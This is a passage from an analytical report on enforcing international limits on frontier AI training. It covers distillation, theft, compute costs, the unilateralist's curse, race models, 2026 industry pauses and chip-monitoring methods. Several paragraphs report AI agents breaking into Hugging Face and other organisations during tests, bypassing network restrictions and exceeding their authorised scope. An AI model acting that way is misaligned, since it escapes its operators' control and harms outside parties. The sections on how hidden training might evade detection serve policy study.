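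An actor can also copy a model's abilities without its weights by distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers to many questions. According to Epoch AI, an early student called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and DistilBERT is far simpler than today's models. Distillation reproduces what a teacher can already do, so it reduces the compute needed to match existing capabilities but does not by itself take an actor past the frontier.

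A distilled model may also match its teacher model better in some areas than in others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weaker results in hacking. This would make sense if the teacher refused to write attacks, since the student would then have few examples to learn from.

Theft gives the actor the complete model with no lag. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The thief pays for an intelligence operation, whose cost has little to do with the size of the training run, because the 2.8 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 fit on a single hard drive. A thief who wanted to build the next model would still need the methods, which often spread legally when employees move to another company.

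All three routes depend on someone else having built the model. If every leading developer obeyed a cap, there would be no new models above it to copy, distil or steal, and an actor that wanted one would have to pay to train its own, though existing models would continue to spread.

### Would costs keep falling under a limit?

The trends above come from years in which the leaders were racing. If the leaders respected a cap, it would limit their performance, and an actor outside the agreement could catch up with and then overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they think the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. How quickly others caught up would depend on whether efficiency research continued.

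Much of that research needs little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for each from the paper that introduced it. By these estimates, eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations. A limit on total operations at the level of GPT-2's training run would also have allowed about half. Nine took a negligible number of operations. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. The model treaty would require no approval or monitoring for training runs below 250 times that amount.

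Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so his count leaves out failed attempts and later full-scale tests. He also had no access to the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has roughly doubled each year. At that pace, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about a thousand H100s, but researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

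Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to expect a larger slowdown. They trained small models with old and new methods and compared how much compute each needed. Most of the improvements they tested saved little, less than tenfold when combined. Switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers saved more, and the saving grew with the level of performance required, from about eightfold at a modest level to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the typical training runs of 2023, the saving would be 352-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct. They infer that large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small ones, and that limits on compute could slow progress substantially.

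The study's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The study also stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI's author considers the source of most efficiency gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past innovations favoured large training runs but suggests a different cause. Researchers may have developed such methods because they expected ever more compute. If so, a cap on compute would lead them to look for methods that work well with less.

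The transformer shows how both findings can be true. Its inventors needed very little compute, but nobody could see its full value until developers had trained large models with it. A secret research group could discover the next such idea and fail to recognise its value. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would not remove the known gains, however, because it is about 77 times the amount of compute for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 352-fold saving.

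A ban on the research itself might matter more than the shortage of chips. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress were proportional to effort, a fall to 10 per cent would lengthen the time needed for a hundredfold gain from 4.2 years to 42, or from 1.1 years to 11. The remaining researchers might pursue the most promising ideas, so that progress depended only on the square root of effort. In that case, the gain would take 13 years or 3.6 years. Both rules are illustrations, and Scher's guess covers people's willingness to break the law, not research by AI systems. Unless the agreement restricted chip design, cheaper chips would also keep reducing costs, although that alone would take almost eighteen years to reduce them a hundredfold.

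### What a violator pays and what enforcement costs

A hundred-day training run at the treaty's compute cap needs 290 H100s, which cost about $9 million. The violator pays only for that cluster, while the enforcers have to account for the equivalent of about twenty million H100s worldwide because they don't know in advance which owner will cheat. They also pay for inspectors at declared sites, a register of new chips and intelligence work to find hidden ones.

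Scher and colleagues concede that complying with their treaty would also mean giving up useful AI, burdening industry and financial markets, ending the American lead and risking leaks of secrets during inspections. They think the halt might have to last for decades, and all members would face these losses and risks throughout, whether or not anyone cheated.

Inspectors' burden is much lighter if the limit is high, because few owners could assemble 145,000 chips and the buildings that house them are visible in satellite images. This advantage gradually disappears as the number of chips needed for a given capability falls. If g is 3, matching the capability of a run the size of GPT-4's, which takes 5,800 H100s today, would take about 215 in three years. Inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, or have watched them from the beginning.

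Some enforcement methods are cheap at any level. Scher suggests copying the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, an average of well over $100 million a year. The chips for a single training run the size of GPT-4's cost more than the programme pays out in a typical year.

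A violator's own bill also includes what it stands to lose:

expected cost = K + p × L

Here K is the direct cost of the project, p is the probability of discovery, and L is the resulting loss from foreign sales, fines, sanctions and confiscated hardware. Suppose a company spends $9 million on chips, has a one-in-ten chance of discovery and would lose $5 billion if discovered. Its expected cost is $509 million, almost all of it from the possible loss. The price of chips therefore matters far less to a company with customers abroad than the size and likelihood of the penalty. A state that is already under sanctions and exports little has a much smaller L, so cheaper training substantially lowers its expected cost. Sanctions also cost the countries that impose them, especially when the target is a large trading partner, so a superpower may expect milder ones.

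### The opposite pattern in geoengineering

The direct cost of stratospheric injection is between a few billion and tens of billions of dollars a year, which many governments can afford without waiting for someone else to bring it down first. But the sponsor must pay it every year for as long as it wants the cooling.

An AI developer pays for a training run once and keeps the weights. The chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $4.5 billion today, roughly as much as two average years of the cooling programme that Reynolds and Wagner cite. If the chip cost of a given capability falls sixfold each year (g = 6), a developer that waited 2.6 years could reach the same capability with $45 million of chips. Running the model would cost extra, but the owner could run it as much or as little as it needed, or stop for a year without losing the model.

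Waiting saves an AI developer a great deal of money but saves a geoengineer very little. The list of states that could afford to cool the planet changes slowly, with their wealth and their aircraft industries. As long as efficiency research continues, more actors will be able to afford a given AI capability each year, and a cap fixed in FLOP would allow steadily more capable models unless the parties kept lowering it.

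## Why an actor would break the limits

As costs fall, more actors can afford to break a limit on AI training. The larger number alone makes a breach more likely, even if all of them mean well, because only one has to misjudge the consequences. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and gave a simple mathematical model of it. Other models cover actors who have different goals, or who keep the gains of a breach while everyone shares the risk.

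### One misjudgement among many

Bostrom and colleagues imagine that any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet with sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide that this would not be good for the world, but the twentieth decides that it would and goes ahead. The outcome depends on the most favourable of the twenty estimates, however far it lies from the average. Auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

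Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and each of n actors has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent for two actors, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty. The estimate for geoengineering therefore depends heavily on whether one counts the twenty nations in this example, the ten that Horton and colleagues consider technically capable, or the two they think could withstand strong opposition.

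The full model derives p from how harmful the act is. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of thinking it positive, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent. If the act is twice as harmful, the chance that at least one of ten actors goes ahead is still 21 per cent.

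The act can also be publishing information. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this did more harm than good. They are surer of the harm done by Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 for sport and a touch of home. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Like the magazine and Austin, a laboratory that publishes a model's weights cannot undo the release.

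The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one actor can block something useful. A treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it will fail more often than it should, because the most pessimistic signatory decides the outcome. A limit on AI could have both problems, because many outsiders could break it and many members could each block changes to it.

### How independent are the errors?

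Leading AI developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and run similar tests, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. In a note to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that real actors are likely to have overlapping information and different starting beliefs, and that including these would make the model far more complex.

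Shared opinions make breaches less likely but more widespread. Suppose each of ten developers has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly deciding to breach the limits. If they judge independently, the chance of at least one breach is 40 per cent. If they form three groups and everyone within a group thinks alike, it falls to 14 per cent. If all ten think alike, it is only 5 per cent, but any breach would involve all ten at once, leaving none of them to object. With independent errors, a unanimous mistake would practically never happen.

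Differences in caution have the opposite effect. Suppose nine developers each have a 1 per cent chance of misjudging and the tenth has a 41 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of a breach rises to 46 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth developer. Inspectors would then gain more from identifying the most confident developer than from counting how many are capable.

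The formula also covers only the first breach, although that breach changes the situation for everyone else. In the crisis that Finke describes, one outsider's chips are enough to make a member want to leave the agreement. That member is reacting to the outsider rather than making an independent misjudgment.

### Remedies and their critics

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The obvious first step is to share evidence and arguments, which may settle the disagreement. But people often still disagree when they all know the same facts, and sharing evidence can itself be dangerous, as it would be with a method for training much stronger models.

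Actors who cannot talk to one another can still correct their own estimates of an act's value. Each asks what the act is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, just as a careful bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth. In an example where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an actor deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. To make this correction, each actor must know roughly how many others there are, and few people or governments reason this way.

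An actor's remaining option is to keep its opinion but let others decide. It can obey existing laws and customs, hold a vote among those able to act, or imagine how such a vote would go. Biologists decided as a group in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

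National law is a poor substitute for such an agreement when the effects cross borders. If every developer obeyed its own government, the government with the most favourable view of a training run would permit it, so the curse would apply to states instead of companies. A vote on a training cap would be biased if only frontier developers took part, because it would exclude everyone who had judged frontier models too dangerous to build. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this bias but do not settle who should vote. A reader commenting on a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds that opinions that all come from one authority should not count as separate judgements.

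The post itself attacks the whole principle. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, that a rule against acting alone would slow progress in every field, and that many lone actors in history did good. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised the historical objection, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the curse may have been useful in the past because people were too deferential for other reasons.

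According to the post, caution is warranted in areas such as weapons technology, but the harms there are widely understood and well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem. That argument is less convincing for frontier AI, because developers and governments disagree about how large the danger is. Another problem, according to the 2013 version, is that conformity helps already powerful groups act together, as it would help the members of a criminal cartel. An agreement among leading AI companies to defer to one another could likewise protect their market position, which is a reason to give outsiders a say.

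Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions usually contain the curse. A chemist may safely send a promising molecule on for further testing despite possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. States negotiating over pollution have to share information and estimates to reach an agreement. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. His test still seems right. No equivalent of drug trials could stop a developer's mistake before a forbidden training run is complete.

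### When the most eager actor decides

The curse assumes that all actors want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) looks at states that want different temperatures. Cutting emissions is expensive, so each state is tempted to be a free rider and let others pay, and together they do too little. A free driver is the opposite, a state that can cool the planet alone and may do too much.

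Four hypothetical states want the planet to be 0, 0.5, 1 and 2°C cooler. Each suffers a loss of 2 for every degree of cooling beyond what it wants and 1 for every degree short of it.

| Cooling | Loss to A (wants 0°C) | Loss to B (wants 0.5°C) | Loss to C (wants 1°C) | Loss to D (wants 2°C) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.5°C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1°C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
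| 2°C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

If cooling costs nothing and nobody can prevent or reverse it, D cools the planet by 2°C. The total loss is then three times the lowest possible and far more than it would be with no cooling. If D wanted 3°C, the planet would cool by 3°C, whatever the other three preferred. Sharing information would not help, because D has made no mistake.

Weitzman proposes a vote in which any increase in cooling needs a supermajority. The required majority is larger the worse too much cooling is compared with too little. In this example too much is twice as bad, so more than two thirds of the states must agree. Three of the four support the first half degree and only two support more, so cooling stops at 0.5°C, where the total loss is lowest. No state has to compensate another, which makes such an agreement simpler than one on emissions. But D has to accept the result, and Weitzman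 presents the scheme as exploratory and dependent on very strong assumptions.

Publishing open weights fits this picture much better than training a frontier model does. Once a developer has a model, publishing it costs almost nothing and makes it available everywhere. If several developers hold similar models, the one most in favour of openness decides for all of them whether such a model becomes public. Training fits poorly because it costs billions of dollars and one developer's model does not replace everyone else's.

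### Private gains and shared losses

A developer that trains a better model keeps much of the benefit, as revenue for a company or as military and economic strength for a state. But if humans could no longer control what a very capable system did, the harm would fall on everyone.

Suppose success would bring the developer a gain of 100 and the rest of the world 300. If control were lost, the developer would lose 200, and the whole world, including the developer, would lose 10,000. The developer would expect a net gain at any risk of loss of control below 33 per cent, but the world as a whole would expect one only below about 4 per cent. The numbers are arbitrary, but whenever the developer's share of the loss is much smaller than its share of the gain, at some levels of risk it will expect to gain by going ahead while the world as a whole expects to lose. A developer that already knew the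 risk exactly would still go ahead at those levels, so neither better information nor the careful reasoning that Bostrom and colleagues recommend would change its decision.

Legal liability could narrow this range by making the developer pay for harm to others, but only up to what the company owns. In purely financial terms, a disaster that would bankrupt it ten times over is therefore little worse for the company than one that would bankrupt it once. Its managers may have other reasons to care, since they would live through the disaster too.

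### A model of the race

States that fear each other have a further reason to go ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The paper, dated May 2026, has not undergone peer review. The model has five quantities:

- the capability gap (Δ), which is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth;
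- the winner's advantage (W), from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of loss of control (C), measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1;
- technological uncertainty (σ), which makes the result depend less on who is ahead;
- the level of safety (s), which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Roussel and colleagues put the chance that a racing state that wins will cause a catastrophe at 15 per cent. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, whose results vary widely. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, while the estimate in an older survey was 31 per cent for a bad or extremely bad outcome.

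If s is a state's own level of safety and s′ its rival's, the state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

The main difficulty is in the last term. A state that pauses still suffers if its rival races, wins and loses control of its AI. Pausing also makes the state less likely to win, because the rival moves faster by racing. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on the values.

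| Name in the model | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both regard loss of control as extremely costly |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but does not want to pause alone |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears losing more than it fears a catastrophe, above all when they are close |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can afford to wait and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

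Under the paper's formulas, two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust case, and above 8.9 both pause, whatever they expect of each other. If the winner's advantage is only 0.7, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also encourages pausing, since doubling σ with W = 1 lowers the boundaries to 0.8 and 2.2.

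These boundaries are surprisingly low. Someone who takes human extinction seriously would probably consider it more than nine times as bad as winning the race is good. If they also accept the 15 per cent risk, they should want to pause even between perfectly matched enemies. If a government believed that racing brought the same extra speed with a risk of only 1 per cent, C would have to reach about 38 before even a joint pause was stable. The difference between governments that race and those that would pause may therefore lie more in how likely they think a disaster is than in how they value survival.

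In the Subversion case, the leader is well ahead. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both states do the same thing. With W and σ as in the first example, the leader pauses and the laggard races whenever C is between about 1 and 3.7. The laggard takes the risk because the leader's pause raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. Yet the chance of catastrophe is only 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race, because the leader will probably still win, and win safely.

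This result depends on the model's definition of a pause, in which a state keeps developing superintelligence, but more slowly and with complete safety, and can still win. Under a lasting ban, the leader would give up any chance of winning, so pausing alone would look much less attractive. In the model, each country is also a single decision-maker, and the race ends at the first success. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause less likely.

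They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear loss of control. Their evidence is mixed. In a 2023 poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and in a 2025 poll, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe. The two questions differ, so the higher figure does not show that concern has grown. The paper also lists government measures, such as the first AI safety summit and the new safety institutes, which date from 2023 and 2024.

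### Would a state race if its rival had stopped?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the beliefs of those who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even under control, it would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own country's democracy. They conclude that a rational state should prefer that nobody build it.

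They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives nothing. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival's choice. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 9, it would need to see more than a 50 per cent chance, so how much trust is needed depends heavily on payoffs that nobody can measure.

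The opposing view is that racing is the dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a better result whatever the rival does. This would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would be better off if neither did. The example above would fit this description if racing alone were worth more than 10. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as a proponent of this view. In October 2025 it argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to a plan announced by the head of Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion in AI.

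That argument shows why the United States would not want to stop alone. It does not show that racing is the dominant strategy, because stopping alone is also a mistake in a trust dilemma. The central disagreement is over what a government would do if it knew its rival had stopped. It would keep going if it thought it could control superintelligence and gain supremacy, but would gladly stop if it shared Katzke and Futerman's fears.

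Katzke and Futerman show how a government could know the danger and still go ahead. In their example, the United States believes that it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system. It builds the system anyway because it believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. If inspections lowered its estimate of the risk from China below 10 per cent, it would hold back without having become any more altruistic.

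### What moves each type of actor

The race models describe superpowers best, and a superpower's strongest motive for breaking the limits would be fear for its security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Such fears can be wrong. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. His disclosure set off the British bomb project, as Bostrom and colleagues recount. He later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

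Smaller states have little hope of winning an AI race, so they have less reason than superpowers to enter it for the winner's advantage. Their more likely motive for exceeding a limit is to avoid depending on a superpower's models. An agreement that guaranteed them access to permitted models would remove much of that motive, but it would do little to reassure a superpower that feared a rival's secret project.

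Market pressure is the main reason a leading developer would break the limits. Rendall and colleagues argue that unsafe development is faster and easier than safe development, so competition rewards companies that loosen their restraints. A company's fear of losing customers resembles a state's fear of losing power, but a government can change a company's incentives by law. If the government enforces the same cap on every company in the country, none of them falls behind domestic competitors by obeying it. They would still worry about foreign competitors, so they may support an international limit but resist a national one.

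Armstrong expects smaller companies to need less caution than giants such as Google, because governments can more easily ban a small company's products afterwards. That does not hold for a follower that publishes open weights to win users, since a later ban cannot remove copies already downloaded. Cloud providers earn only rent from a forbidden training run and could lose their business if convicted, so legal risk should deter them more than any other actor, provided they know what their customers are doing.

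The unilateralist's curse applies most directly to small groups and insiders who believe they are serving the public. Some will consider a limit unjust, and others will not believe in the danger. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 projects in 37 countries that were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), and several people involved dismissed safety concerns. Few of the projects could have afforded a frontier model, but falling costs may change that. Penalties will deter only those who expect to get caught.

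### Promises and pauses in 2026

In 2026 several companies had to decide for themselves whether to hold back. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor and *The end of voluntary pauses*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. This is close to what the race model predicts. In the winner-takes-all case, an actor level with its rival pauses alone only if C exceeds 8.9, while a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning pauses once C exceeds about 1. Anthropic may have made the change because it thought its lead was too small, rather than because it had come to think AI safer.

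Both leading American companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI halted for two weeks the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic suspended its outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, the riskier part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. It announced this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

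OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training bypassed network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and paused the rest of its training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

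These decisions count against the claim that competition always forces a company to continue. OpenAI gave up time while its rivals were free to keep working. But the companies were reacting to failures of their own systems, for which they could expect lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Much of the possible harm would therefore have fallen on the companies themselves, unlike the shared loss in the race model. The pauses with a stated length were also short, and stopping for two weeks to repair security does not show that a company would leave a profitable model untrained for years because a treaty forbade it.

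In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and pledged to match that promise, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). This resembles the first step Katzke and Futerman recommend for getting out of a trust dilemma, in which one side commits to cooperate if the other does. However, the promises were about access for evaluators, and neither man promised to train less.

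Meta took a different position. Rendall and colleagues report that in August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, September 2026). Meta thus behaved much like the companies it disagreed with. It delayed a model when it saw a problem itself, but opposed a general limit that would have applied even when it saw none.

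President Trump rejected a slowdown in similar terms, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the race model, this means he believes the winner's advantage is close to 1. Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions, which suggests it also considers the risk low. Together these beliefs put the United States in the Preemption case, where it would race regardless of what China did. The administration has acted less consistently, repeatedly loosening export controls and allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

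Claims about a race may also serve commercial interests. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from light regulation and may exaggerate the Chinese threat or sincerely believe in it. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but warn that China could feel compelled to try if it became convinced that the United States was racing.

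## How unilateral action could be detected, deterred and answered

Anyone considering breaking a limit on AI must weigh the chance that others will notice and intervene. To stop a breach, others must detect it, find out who is responsible, agree on a response and carry it out before the actor finishes.

### Breakout time

In arms control, breakout time is the time a violator needs from the decision to break a limit until it has the forbidden capability. The other parties can prevent this only if

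time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s ready in a data centre and begins a forbidden training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 145 days. If its rivals notice on day 30 and need 50 days for the other three steps, they stop the run on day 80. If they notice on day 100, they aren't ready to stop it until day 150, five days after the state has finished the model. They could still seize the chips to limit how many copies the state can run, or punish the state to discourage others, but they could no longer prevent it from getting the model.

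The state in this example already had its chips, and one that first had to buy them and build a data centre would give others months or years of extra warning. Scher and colleagues concede that their model treaty may leave breakout time short, because it lets owners keep their chips to run existing models. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. The treaty therefore lets its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, cap yearly chip production so that no member can stockpile. It also mentions chips that the Council could switch off remotely. The Council could then act almost immediately, but rival governments would have to trust the hardware.

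The treaty's procedure also takes time. A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, which is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation. If the Council then orders an inspection, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. An accuser that waits for the explanation may need six days to get inspectors on site, plus the time the Council takes to decide.

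The table shows the treaty's estimates of how hard a hidden site is to find, and how long a training run there would take at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents at the site | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to the treaty's cap | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 4 years |
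| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | 10 months | 400 years |

Detection protects a high compute limit fairly well, because a site small enough to escape notice would need decades for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But a violator with 10,000 hidden chips could pass the treaty's cap before it had to explain itself, so detection is poor protection for a limit that low.

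Governments could respond sooner if they acted on weaker evidence, but they would accuse more innocent parties. Suppose 2 of 1,000 data centres are cheating, and a test catches 90 per cent of cheats but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites. It would flag about 50 honest sites and 2 dishonest ones, so fewer than 4 per cent of its alarms would be real. Flagging only sites that also fail a second, independent test with the same error rates would raise that share to about 39 per cent, but it would take more time and miss a few more cheats. A 4 per cent chance of cheating is enough to justify asking a question, but a government should be far surer before attacking a data centre.

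### What each kind of monitoring can show

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, inspectors must check that known chips do what their owners declare and that nobody has a large number of undeclared ones. The paper describes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a violator who defeats one may fail at the next. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices that read the data passing between chips or measure their power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. All six are meant to verify compliance with rules on thousands of chips running for months, so they offer little help against a small group.

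Scher lists 28 mechanisms for the harder task of checking that nobody does forbidden research. Eight target secret projects, twelve target declared organisations and five target the use of known chips. The other three are meant to prevent the development or spread of dangerous models, algorithms and data. This table groups the methods from both works by what they observe. The matches between methods and actors are partly inferred.

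| Method | What it can show | Most useful against | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | How many chips an owner has, and where | States, cloud providers | Records and physical counts work now; remote location checks need more secure chips |
| Monitoring of chip use | What known chips are computing | Leading developers, cloud providers | Mostly needs years of development |
| Inspections and resident auditors | Whether a site matches its declaration | Companies, member states | Long used in other fields; needs legal access |
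| Power and satellite data | That a large site exists, but seldom what it computes | Large state projects | Available now |
| Intelligence | Purchases, recruitment, hidden sites | Secret state projects | Available now; hard for others to check |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that insiders know about | State projects, companies | Ready to set up |
| Research monitoring | New methods and forbidden experiments | Developers, academics | Written declarations are easy; automated review needs testing |

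*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and training might be spread across many modest sites. Inspectors could start now by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, once engineers have protected chips better against tampering, the time a chip takes to answer servers in known places could show where it is. Scher and colleagues want existing chips registered as well as new ones, since even a small share of the existing stock could support a dangerous project.

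Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. One method is compute accounting, in which the owner records the work its chips do and inspectors repeat a sample of it to check the record. They then work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run. A run at the treaty's cap takes about 700,000 H100-hours. In a month, 10,000 H100s supply 7.2 million hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of those hours to rule out such a run. Under a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to account for only about a fifth of the hours that 100,000 chips supply in six months.

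To repeat the work without exposing a company's secrets, the inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trust, and someone would have to build it first. In November 2024 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. In June 2026 Scher still listed monitoring chip use among the methods that need significant research. Inspectors could partly make up for missing technology with more physical access, if the host allowed it.

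Inspections have a long record in other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, with no right of refusal, though no member has ever done so. The model treaty's inspection power is weaker because its Council must agree unanimously to an inspection, so the United States and China could each veto one on its own territory. The RAND paper suggests that others could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, or that an agreement could define it as a violation.

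Satellites and power records cannot replace inspectors, because a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one running a model for customers. The RAND paper therefore uses satellite images only as a supplement. Intelligence services can learn more about a data centre's purpose, for example from unusual hiring or chip rentals. But Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, since only its chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace.

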